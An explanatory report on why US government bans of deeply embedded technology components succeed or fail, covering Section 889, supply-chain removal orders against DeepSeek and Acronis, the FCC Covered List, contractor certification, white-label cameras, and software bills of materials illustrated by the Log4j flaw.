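# Why bans on deeply embedded technology components succeed or fail

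## What a component ban is and how to judge whether it worked

A component ban is a government rule against a part that sits inside other products, such as a manufacturer's radio unit in a phone network, an antivirus engine on office computers, or an AI model behind a search box. Users often cannot see the part, and owners sometimes do not know they have it. Until 16 September 2026, the website of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and proposed rules, offered a search tool that ran on Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tool disappeared that day, at about the time people began posting about it on social media. Reuters could not establish when the site's operators had added it (*US government website used AI search tool from China*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

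That tool was easy to remove because the site had other ways to search and nothing else seems to have relied on it. Most of the components that governments have tried to ban are used in thousands of places, and removing one tends to break something.

### What makes a component deeply embedded

A component is a physical or software part of a larger product or system. It is deeply embedded when many systems use it, often through intermediaries, so owners may not know they have it and cannot remove it without changing something else. How deeply a component is embedded depends on roughly four things.

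One difficulty for a regulator is the number of copies and variants. Alibaba's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, passed 3 billion downloads worldwide in the six months to August 2026, Rai (2026) reported in Fortune, and developers had built more than 300,000 derivative models from them. The download figure overstates the number of systems in use, since one team may download the same file many times. The derivatives are probably the bigger problem for a regulator, because developers can give them any name.

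It also matters how many companies stand between a component's maker and its user. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed orders against two software suppliers, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the backup-software company Acronis, and both orders cover more than the supplier's direct sales. The DeepSeek order includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Acronis order includes copies that agencies got through resellers. Suppose an agency buys a document tool from an American vendor, which licenses the summarising feature from a smaller firm, which runs it on some developer's model. The agency would have to ask two companies to find out whose model it is.

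Removing a component also affects whatever depends on it. Acronis tools make backups and guard against intruders, which requires privileged or root access, effectively full control of the machines they protect. DHS gave that access as one of its reasons for acting, according to *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*, an alert that the law firm Wiley Rein published in November 2026. The access also makes the tools awkward to remove. An agency needs another backup system running before it switches the old one off, and it may need the old program to open the old backups.

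A component that takes regular updates keeps a channel open to its maker, which is often what worries a government. The same updates can also help the government enforce a ban. An antivirus program that stops receiving new virus definitions is soon close to useless, so a government that can stop the updates can push users off the product without visiting their offices. An AI model on the user's own servers needs nothing further from its developer. The developer cannot reach it, but the government also has no supply to cut off.

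### Four legal tools

The United States has used four kinds of rule against components, and they differ mostly in who must follow them. Much of the law is recent. *Summary of "Banned in D.C."*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four federal measures since 2018.

A procurement ban stops a government, and often its contractors, from buying or using a component. The usual American example is Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It forbids federal agencies to buy telecoms and surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies and their affiliates, or to award contracts to companies that use such equipment. The second part gives the rule most of its reach, since even a firm selling office chairs to the government has to check its own telephone system. A similar ban on chips should take effect on 23 December 2027.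 According to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), it will cover products traceable to three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Tracing chips is difficult because they are small and may have passed through several assemblers.

A procurement ban leaves in place what an agency already owns unless a removal order requires the agency to take it out by a deadline. The main federal version of these measures comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) traces to a 2017 directive in which DHS told agencies to stop using the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. The act created an interagency council that reviews suppliers and recommends "exclusion" (no new purchases), "removal" (replacement of what is there) or both. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security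 Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that DHS can act on the advice for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The first order under the act came in September 2025, when the intelligence director targeted Acronis. The DHS order on Acronis gives civilian agencies 180 days to remove the software and gave them 60 days to ask for an exception.

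Under the council's rules, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), the only non-federal bodies that must remove a product under these orders are prime contractors and subcontractors to federal agencies. An American bank can therefore go on using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out. Even contractors may not be covered at first. Under the standard contract clause, a DHS order applies automatically only to civilian solicitations and contracts that agencies issue after the order becomes public, and older contracts need an amendment. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) noted in October that the order dated from July. (The copy that Bot Mutiny quotes is dated 24 July, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal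 civilian agencies* (2026) gives 26 June.) So for about three months the order bound the agencies without automatically binding their suppliers.

Other laws can push private owners to remove equipment. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 led to the long and costly replacement of Huawei and ZTE equipment in small American carriers' networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid* that an August 2026 executive order could require grid operators to isolate or replace foreign equipment already in use.

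A sales ban stops a supplier from selling, updating or servicing a component in a country, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department holds the broadest American power of this kind, under Executive Order 13873 of May 2019. The department's final rule in the Federal Register (2024) traces that order to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest.

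The Secretary of Commerce's power applies to transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS). The eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* defines an ICTS transaction broadly, as acquiring, importing, installing, dealing in or using the technology, including software updates, repairs and hosting apps for download. Importing includes electronic transmission, and the parties to a transaction include the end user. To act, the Secretary needs a link to a foreign adversary, such as a maker headquartered in one, and a finding of undue or unacceptable risk. Under the eCFR's *§ 791.1 Purpose*, the link exists even if the adversary's company only maintains, updates or services the product, so a device made in Ohio can qualify if a company under an adversary's jurisdiction sends it updates.

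The Secretary makes an initial determination, and the parties answer it and may offer measures to reduce the risk. A final determination then prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it with conditions. The Secretary can also decide when and how a prohibited transaction ends, which in practice is how a grace period would be granted. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that banning all risky Chinese technology is expensive and impractical, but also that many proposals for mitigating the risk are inadequate (CNAS, 2025).

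Commerce's role overlaps with that of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, which keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk. New devices on the list cannot get the authorisation required for sale in the United States. *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment* (Li, 2026) reported one extension of the ban in June. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Jeydel says the run of FCC rules raises serious questions about the Commerce office's current purpose.

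An export control, by contrast, requires permission to send a technology abroad or give it to foreigners, so it binds the exporter and anyone who re-exports the goods. The government is trying to keep a component out of someone else's systems, which are at least as hard to see inside. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule meant to stop companies that may not receive advanced American AI chips from renting time on them in a third country's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that, since 19 November, a licence has been required for advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule also added licence requirements for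 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

### Three tests of success

People often use different tests to judge whether a ban worked. The removal test is whether the component is gone from the systems in question, the market test is whether the supplier has lost the market, and the danger test is whether the danger that led to the ban has fallen. A ban can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

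The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in September 2026 that federal spending with the five Chinese companies covered by Section 889 fell after the law took effect and was zero in three of the fiscal years up to 2025. GAO's *Better Information Sharing Needed to Ensure Compliance with Foreign-Sourced Equipment Prohibitions* also reports that nearly 90 per cent of companies with active federal contracts in fiscal year 2025 had declared that they do not use the equipment. On the market test, this is a good result for one customer, the federal government. The figures are less informative about removal. The spending figure covers money paid to the five companies, so it would presumably miss a camera from one of them inside another firm's security system, and the 90 per cent figure counts declarations rather than cameras.

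The DeepSeek order could have the opposite result. Agencies might remove every copy with little effect on DeepSeek, because its private American customers can keep using it. Alibaba likewise lost only one user when the search tool on the Federal Register site stopped using Qwen. Airbnb also uses Qwen, but when two House committees took an interest in April 2026, they only sent it a letter asking for details.

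The danger test is harder to apply, partly because the answer depends on which danger is meant. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin worried mainly about data. He wrote that DeepSeek's models store it on servers in China and that prompts may carry sensitive material there. That worry applies to the service DeepSeek hosts, but much less to a copy that an agency downloads and runs on its own machines. Senator Mark Warner made the same distinction about the use of Qwen on the Federal Register site. He thought the risk depended on whether data had left the government's boundary for systems that Alibaba controls. The documents on that site are public anyway. Representative John Moolenaar objected to any federal use of a Chinese model because it deepens dependence. Taking the tool down reduced a small danger if Moolenaar is right, but may have reduced none on Warner's account.

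Removal can also come too late to undo the danger. Whatever agency staff typed into DeepSeek's own service before the order is in China, and uninstalling the software will not bring it back. Mullin seems to have had a similar concern when, as CyberScoop reported, he encouraged agencies to strengthen their controls in case someone had already gained access through the tool. The danger can also fall while the component stays in place. A grid operator that isolates a suspect device from outside networks fails the removal test because it still owns the device, but it has closed the route by which the maker could have sent it commands.

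Officials report a lot about the removal and market tests and little about danger, probably because purchases and deadlines leave records, while an intrusion that a ban prevented does not.

### Counting what a removal achieves

The removal test at least allows some arithmetic. A component leaves for good only if the rule covers the system it sits in, someone finds it there, the owner takes it out in time, and nobody puts it back. So:

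share removed = share covered by the rule × share of that found × share of that taken out by the deadline × share that stays out

Each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step, so the shares can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another. This is a bookkeeping aid, not a published model, and the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose 1,000 systems in a country contain the component. The rule covers 900 of them (0.9). Owners find the component in 630 of those (0.7), remove it from 504 by the deadline (0.8), and keep it out of 479 (0.95). The product of the four shares is about 0.48, so more than half of the systems still have the component even though each share is at least 0.7. The ministry in charge will truthfully report 80 per cent removal, because it knows of only 630 installations and 504 of those were removed.

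Of the 521 systems that still contain the component, 100 were never covered by the rule, 270 were never identified, 126 missed the deadline, and about 25 had it removed but later reintroduced. If the ministry spent heavily on the late systems and got them all done on time, the share of systems free of the component would rise to about 0.60. If it found every installation and owners worked no faster than before, the share would reach 0.68. The money usually goes to the late systems because their owners and locations are already known.

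On coverage, the CSET report *Examining Government Approaches to Foreign Technology Threats* used public procurement records to identify at least 1,681 state and local bodies that, between 2015 and 2021, bought the kinds of equipment or services that Section 889 bars federal agencies from buying. Some of those purchases came before the federal ban, so the number does not measure defiance of it. Most of the buyers broke no rule, since only five states had adopted their own procurement limits on national security grounds.

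The share found is hard to measure because nobody knows how many banned components remain undiscovered. It can only be estimated, at best by searching a sample of systems thoroughly and extrapolating. Sharing knowledge would help, and GAO's main criticism regarding Section 889 was that the two agencies with the most experience of it do not broadly share what they have learned about the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. An exception or waiver (official permission to keep a banned component for a time or a purpose) lowers the deadline share for as long as it lasts, even if it is justified. The last share drops when a software update or a new subcontractor brings the component back, so it would make little sense to issue a removal order without a procurement ban.

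The calculation also treats all 1,000 systems as equal. If ten of them control power stations and the rest run hotel televisions, a ministry could reach 0.48, or even 0.98, without changing any of the ten.

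## Defining the forbidden component and making buyers certify

The number of systems a ban covers depends on how the rule describes the component. A rule can name a maker, name an owner or country, describe a technical property, or describe the component's function. Recent American rules have used all four approaches, and each leaves gaps.

### Four ways to name a target

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC's Covered List was at first aimed at communications and surveillance products tied to named entities in China or Russia. Because most devices that emit radio waves need the FCC's authorisation, the commission can keep a listed product off the market by refusing to authorise it, without inspecting shops. The FCC does not choose the entries itself. It added foreign-made drones in December 2025 based on a national security determination by an interagency body of the executive branch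 (FCC, 2025).

A ban that lists companies by name stops working when a listed company's equipment is sold under another name or its parts go into another company's product. The FCC has spent much of the past year on this problem. In October 2025 it clarified what "produced by" means and which changes to already authorised equipment it forbids (FCC, 2025). A further order closed what the commission called "the component part loophole" by refusing authorisation to devices that contain certain "logic-bearing" hardware, which presumably means parts such as processors and not brackets or cables (FCC, 2026).

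Meanwhile, the list has been moving away from naming companies. Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List* dates the entry for foreign-produced drones to 22 December 2025 and the one for foreign-produced consumer routers to 23 March 2026. Power inverters (which convert the output of solar panels for the grid) and advanced robots followed. The drone entry also covers "critical components", including batteries, motors, cameras and software. Sellers cannot avoid the entry by rebranding because it names no brands. However, a router from a friendly country is now treated the same as one from Shenzhen. For routers, inverters and robots, Pillsbury explains, the only way to get an exception is a conditional approval from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) or from DHS. The drone entry has needed exemptions too, and the FCC (2026) has already had to continue some of them.

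A ban can cover subsidiaries by naming their owner. Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence, but a listed company could go on buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed ones. According to the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), stakes held by different listed firms are added together, so the rule covers a company in which one listed firm holds 30 per cent and another holds 25 per cent. The rule also applies at each step in a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, then C is covered, although the listed firm's indirect share of C is only a quarter.

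A company that is 49 per cent owned by a listed firm is not covered, and neither is one that a listed firm controls only through contracts or patents. The exporter also has to find out who owns its customer, which can be hard where ownership records are not public.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. It was due to return automatically a year later, but on 5 November 2026 BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as a further step in the truce. BIS had expected the first year's pause to spare exporters only 245 licence applications, perhaps because few such sales take place or because exporters would rather drop a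 doubtful customer than apply.

A ban can define the forbidden component by a technical property, which an engineer can measure no matter who made the part. American encryption controls in the 1990s, for example, set a limit on key length. But a maker can design a part that falls just under the limit, as Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023 with AI chips for China. Measuring a component also doesn't show who can access it after it is sold, which is usually what worries the government.

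Commerce's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 defines the components it covers by function. They are the hardware and software that let a passenger vehicle communicate by radio at frequencies above 450 megahertz, including mobile, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth links, and the software of automated driving systems. The rule bans these components if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for hardware without a model year. A carmaker under Chinese control may not sell cars with these systems in the United States, even if it developed the software there.

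Carmakers and hardware importers must file a declaration of conformity with Commerce, normally 60 days before the first sale or import of a model year. In it they state that they have checked their supply chains and hold the evidence. Commerce first proposed that they also submit bills of materials, but dropped this requirement after industry comments.

The exemptions reflect what the department thought it could trace. Software that a Chinese-linked supplier finished before 17 March 2026 may stay if no such supplier maintains or alters it afterwards. This fits a concern about updates more than about old code. Car software still needs security fixes, however, so someone else has to learn to maintain it. Open-source software is exempt unless a company has modified it for its own product and kept the changes private. Engineers in China contribute to Linux, which runs in many cars, and nobody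 could separate their code from the rest. AI models derived from Chinese open-weight models pose a harder version of the same problem. The rule also excludes heavy vehicles and the sensors of automated driving systems.

### What Section 889 forbids

Section 889 mixes these methods. It names Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and adds "any subsidiary or affiliate" without setting an ownership percentage. For the last three companies, the ban also depends on function. It covers their equipment only when the purpose is public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or another national security use. The Defense Secretary can add companies connected to the Chinese government.

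Part A of the section, in force since 13 August 2019, bars agencies from obtaining equipment or services that use the covered products as a "substantial or essential component" of any system, or as critical technology. Part B, in force since 13 August 2020, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that uses such equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the federal work.

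*Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020) is the interim rule for Part B from DoD, GSA and NASA, which jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Under the rule, Part A passes down to every subcontractor, but Part B applies only to the prime contractor, because that is the only company with which the agency "enters into a contract". So a firm that sells office chairs to the government has to check its own cameras, but the factory that makes the chairs' wheels does not. There is no minimum value, and ordinary off-the-shelf goods are included.

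The regulation defines a "substantial or essential component" as any component "necessary for the proper function or performance" of a piece of equipment, system or service. Size and price don't matter, so the definition excludes very little, even though the term suggests a test of importance. A cheap processor from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, is essential to any camera that uses it, whatever the brand, because the camera does not work without it.

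Contractors have certified for six years without official definitions of some of the other terms. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which consists of the same three agencies and the White House procurement office, proposed a rewrite that would define "system" and "video surveillance equipment" for the first time (*Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul*, 2026). According to *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the rewrite would also stop defining "critical technology" by reference to export-control lists and define it as any technology a system cannot adequately function without.

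The statute has two exceptions. One is for services that connect to another company's facilities, such as roaming or backhaul (the links that carry traffic between the edge of a network and its core). The other is for equipment that cannot route or inspect user traffic. DoD, GSA and NASA read the first exception as applying only to services that an agency buys, so a contractor that relies on covered equipment to get backhaul from its own internet provider does not qualify. The June 2026 proposal would exclude some activities from what counts as "use", including commercial sales, maintenance, testing and an employee's use of personal equipment.

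### Certifying through several tiers of suppliers

A hypothetical company maintains the heating in federal buildings and rents its own offices. Its landlord hired a security installer, who bought cameras from a distributor, which bought them from an American brand, which had them made in China.

The company starts by reading the rule, which the government estimated would take 20 hours, plus 8 more for the contract clause if the company wins an award. It then lists its phones, routers and cameras, and the services it depends on, and searches its invoices, contracts and asset registers for the five named manufacturers and any affiliates it knows of. DoD, GSA and NASA define this "reasonable inquiry" as one designed to uncover information "in the entity's possession" about who produced or provided the equipment, and they add that it need not include an audit.

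Many companies also write to their suppliers. Each supplier usually answers from its own records and may ask the next one down. In the example, the landlord has the installer's invoice, the installer has the distributor's, and the distributor has the American brand's name. The factory is four steps from the company that has to sign. Its name is in the brand's files, and the brand may not want to share it.

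The company has to put the Part A clause in its subcontracts for the goods it delivers to the government. Under the current rules, a contractor must make a reasonable inquiry before stating what it uses, but not before stating what it will supply (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*). The June proposal would require an inquiry before either statement.

A company that finds nothing declares in the government's contractor database that it "does not" use covered equipment. At first, companies had to make this certification, officially called a representation, with every offer. A second interim rule from DoD, GSA and NASA (2020), issued that August, replaced this with a yearly statement for companies that answer "does not", while those that answer "does" still have to give details with each offer. If a covered camera turns up during a contract, the company has one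 business day to report it. The June proposal would allow 72 hours and drop the separate statement. A company would instead certify that it complies by submitting an offer, unless it attaches a disclosure.

A company that finds a Hikvision camera can replace it, or answer that it "does" use covered equipment and hope for a waiver. To get an agency waiver, the company had to justify the extra time, give a full account of the covered equipment in its supply chain and present a plan for phasing it out. The agency then had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, give 15 days' notice before granting the waiver and inform Congress afterwards. DoD, GSA and NASA expected this to take at least a few weeks, and noted that an agency in a hurry could pick a bidder that needed no waiver. Agency waivers could not run past 13 August 2022, but the Director of National Intelligence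 can still grant waivers with no fixed end date.

Companies have little incentive to search thoroughly, because one that finds a banned component has to pay for a replacement or risk the contract, while one that checks only its paperwork and finds nothing can bid right away.

### Penalties for a false certification

Penalties for false statements are meant to deter inaccurate certifications. An inaccurate certification breaches the contract and can lead to its termination. The larger threat is the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover up to three times its losses, and a private whistleblower can sue on its behalf for a share of the money. The act covers people who knew their claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth.

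The False Claims Act has produced large settlements in related areas. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million in July 2025 over allegations that it had sold the government machines whose software had security flaws. Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors* covers this and six other cybersecurity settlements. ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million in a whistleblower case over cybersecurity terms in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, according to Smoak (2026), *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*. In the largest of these settlements, two companies and four affiliated warehouse firms agreed to pay $549.5 million over evaded duties on Chinese aluminium, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$549.5 Million Penalty in False Claims Act Case Against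 Duty Evasion*.

None of these cases involves Section 889, and there seems to be no announced settlement that does. The reasonable-inquiry standard probably explains part of this. A company that checked its records and found an American brand name did what the rule required, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it acted recklessly or knew its certification was false. The threat works mainly against companies with incriminating emails, which an insider has to produce. Whistleblower suits by such insiders also face a constitutional challenge, which most district courts have rejected but one federal judge in Florida has accepted, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

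### White-label cameras

A search of records misses white-label cameras because the records list the seller's brand instead of the manufacturer. Hikvision and Dahua both made large numbers of cameras for other companies to sell under their own names, and the trade publication IPVM has compiled directories that list dozens of these brands for each maker.

Federal agencies had the same trouble with their own buildings. In July 2019, a month before Part A took effect, Bloomberg reported that at least 1,700 Hikvision and Dahua cameras were still running in places that had banned them. The estimate came from Forescout, a company that some agencies had hired to identify the devices on their networks. Its software examines how a device behaves on the network, so relabeling a camera doesn't hide it. Late in 2021, TechCrunch and IPVM found in purchasing records that at least three federal agencies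 had bought equipment from Lorex. The law plainly covered Lorex, then a wholly owned subsidiary of Dahua, but the statute doesn't name it, so buyers had to know who owned the company.

Sellers sometimes hide a product's origin deliberately. In November 2019 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Aventura Technologies, a security-equipment company on Long Island, with selling Chinese-made products to the armed forces and other agencies as American-made. According to the prosecutors, body cameras that the Air Force had bought contained a stored image of the logo of China's Ministry of Public Security. The alleged scheme began years before Section 889, and the charges were fraud and unlawful importation. The same deception could also mislead a contractor certifying under Section 889, because a reasonable inquiry does not have to include looking inside the device.

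Part of the June 2026 proposal seems to be aimed at this. It would define "produced" to include designing a product, developing it or licensing the intellectual property in it, so a camera that Dahua designed and another factory assembled would count as Dahua's. That would settle the legal question, but the heating company would still have to find out who designed its landlord's cameras.

Distributors are better placed than buyers to know what a product contains. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* announces a settlement in which Resideo and its distribution business, ADI, agreed to stop selling Dahua and Hikvision products in the state. Nebraska relied on consumer-protection law and alleged that the companies had sold home cameras with misleading labels. The radio station 105.3 The Bone reported that the companies denied this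 and that the case ended without a trial or a finding of wrongdoing. The case was small and involved household cameras, not federal purchases. Still, a single agreement with a distributor covers all its later sales in Nebraska without requiring customers to identify the products.

### Whether broad definitions are worth their cost

Contractors object that broad definitions raise costs without finding more equipment, and the government's own figures give that objection considerable support. DoD, GSA and NASA estimated in 2020 that Part B would cost industry at least $12 billion in its first year and the government another $11 billion. Almost all of that was for paperwork. The agencies assumed three hours' work at $94.76 an hour for each of some 39 million awards a year, or about $11 billion, and the same amount for officials to read the forms. The estimate excludes the cost of searching for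 or replacing equipment because the agencies had no usable data on either. They guessed that about 5,140 contractors would find something to report, about five times each, or roughly one report for every 1,500 certifications.

They estimated that it would cost industry about $2.4 billion a year after that, but they counted only newly registered companies. That makes little sense, because every bidder would have had to keep filling in the form. They also expected higher prices, fewer bidders and some needs that no supplier would meet.

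Narrow definitions are easy to evade. A ban on finished products sold under one of five company names would miss white-label cameras, Lorex recorders and HiSilicon chips. The FCC's Covered List began with named companies, and over the past year the commission has added whole product categories and a rule about parts.

The $11 billion cost came from how often companies had to certify and had little to do with how broadly the government defined the component. Most of it should have disappeared once most companies could certify annually. The FAR Council's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) put the paperwork for Section 889, the supply-chain exclusion orders and some new rules on sensitive information at a combined 213,987 hours a year. The 2020 estimate implied about 117 million hours for the offer-by-offer statements alone, and the definition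 of covered equipment had not narrowed in between. The two figures are not directly comparable, and neither is a good guide to the cost of searching for the equipment.

Broadening the definition does little on its own, though. Suppose, as before, that a ministry's rule covers 900 of 1,000 systems and owners find the component in 630 of them. The ministry then widens the definition to cover the other 100, all white-label, and owners who check only their invoices find 10. The total found rises to 640, but the share found falls from 70 to 64 per cent, so the wider rule looks worse in the ministry's report even though it does slightly more good. To find many more, owners would need information that is not in their files.

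The ban on Chinese chips due in December 2027 is partly a response to the cost argument. The proposed rule restricts contractors' use of the chips only in "critical systems", meaning national security systems, and exempts chips in equipment already in place, according to Inside Government Contracts. The FAR Council said it was worried about overreach where the risk is low and the government is a small part of the market. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, another Wiley Rein alert, reports that the Council still put the cost at more than $1 billion over ten years.

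The proposal also changes who has to investigate owners. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it covers the three named chipmakers, their affiliates, and any company that the Defense or Commerce Secretary determines to be owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to a foreign government of concern. A determination takes effect only when the Federal Register publishes it. For companies added this way, one office with access to intelligence does the research, and contractors look up the result. Under Section 889, most contractors have had to work out for themselves that Lorex belonged to Dahua.

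## Finding the component: software bills of materials

Banned code is harder to find than a white-label camera, which someone can take down and open. The code can sit inside a program that an agency bought for an unrelated purpose, and it will not appear on the invoice or the screen. The usual proposal for finding it is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software components inside a product. If every product had an accurate list, an agency could find a banned component by searching a database.

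### Direct and indirect dependencies

Programmers rarely write all the code in a program. They take ready-made packages from public collections such as Maven Central, the main one for Java. A package that the developers chose themselves is a direct dependency. It usually needs other packages, which need others in turn, and these are the program's indirect (or transitive) dependencies. A tool called a package manager fetches them automatically, so the developers may never see their names. If a payroll system's developers add a package for making PDF reports, they may bring in a dozen others.

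Log4j, a free Java package that keeps a log of what a program does, often arrives this way. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In December 2021, a flaw in version 2, known as Log4Shell, became public. When a certain kind of text appeared in a log message, Log4j could fetch code from an address in that text and run it. An attacker could take over a server by typing the right string into any text box whose contents the program logged. US government analysts scored the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10.

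About a week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 Java packages that depended on the affected code, more than 8 per cent of Maven Central. It cut the figure to just over 17,000, or about 4 per cent, after the official description of the flaw narrowed to one of Log4j's two main parts. Of the packages in the first count, only about 7,000 depended on Log4j directly. More than 80 per cent had it more than one level down, and most had it five levels down.

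A deeply embedded component takes longer to fix as well as to find. If a payroll program uses a report package that uses Log4j, the makers of the report package normally have to release a new version before the payroll developers get the fix. Java packages also tend to specify one particular version of each package they use, so a fix may not spread until each maintainer in the chain updates the version specified. About 13 per cent of the packages affected by the Log4j flaw had a fix within a week, which Google considered a massive effort. Fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in Maven Central had ever received a fix.

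*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes the search for Log4j. Nobody had a "customer list", because the volunteers who maintain Log4j do not know who uses their code. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw while it was compiling a public list of affected products with help from outside researchers. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about 16 years of work for one person.

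The organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but the Board found that few could respond that well. It expected vulnerable copies to stay in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so much of the known harm was the cost of finding and fixing vulnerable copies.

Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reports in *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025. About 13 per cent of those downloads, roughly 40 million, were vulnerable to Log4Shell. Across ten countries, the share ranged from 8 per cent to 29 per cent in India, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*. Automated build systems download the same file repeatedly, so the number of vulnerable systems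 may be far smaller. Yet Log4j was in most respects an easy case, because the replacement was free and did the same job, and every affected organisation had its own reasons to switch. Owners of a banned component often have to pay for a substitute and may not share the government's worry.

### How suppliers make an SBOM

A supplier can make an SBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs. Before the build, a tool can read the developers' files. The manifest lists only the direct dependencies, which are the packages the developers asked for. Many projects also have a lockfile, in which the package manager records the exact version of every package it selected, including indirect dependencies.

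A tool can record each package as it is added during the build. This probably gives the most accurate list, but only someone who can run the build can produce it. In a 2026 survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 39 per cent of respondents generated SBOMs during the build, the most common choice, according to Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test*.

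A tool can also scan the finished product for traces of its components, such as leftover package records, file names or fingerprints of known files. Anyone with a copy of the product can do this, including the agency that bought it. But compiled or hand-copied code leaves few traces.

One product can therefore have three honest SBOMs with different contents. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries, asks authors to state which kind they have made. That is one of 17 fields in the guidance. Nine describe the list itself, and the other eight describe each component. The two formats in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX, set out how to write the fields so that a computer can read them. For a hypothetical payroll program called PayDesk, the entry for Log4j might contain:

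| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Component version | 2.14.1 |
| Component producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 |
| Component licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Component hash value and algorithm | a 64-character string computed from the file, using SHA-256 |
| Dependency relationship | ReportMaker 5.0 needs log4j-core; PayDesk 3.2 needs ReportMaker 5.0 |

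The identifier is a package URL, which gives the collection, publisher, package and version in a fixed order so that a program can match it exactly. The hash works as a fingerprint because any change to the file produces a different hash.

### Searching for component X

Suppose an agency runs 400 software products and needs to know which contain Log4j. It starts from its inventory, since it can't request an SBOM for a product it has forgotten. It asks each supplier for the SBOM of the installed version, because a new release can have different contents, and loads the ones it receives into a database. It gets SBOMs for 300 products, searches them for Log4j's package URL without the version number, and finds 40 matches.

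If a ban covers only some versions of a component, the software bill of materials has to list the correct version. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked up the Python package setuptools in a public database of security flaws. The identifier with an exact version returned two flaws, while the one without a version returned six, and the user could not tell which applied. A ban on the whole component is simpler because it covers every version.

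The dependency field shows who has to act. The agency usually can't remove Log4j from PayDesk on its own, so it has to call PayDesk's maker, who may have to wait for the maker of ReportMaker.

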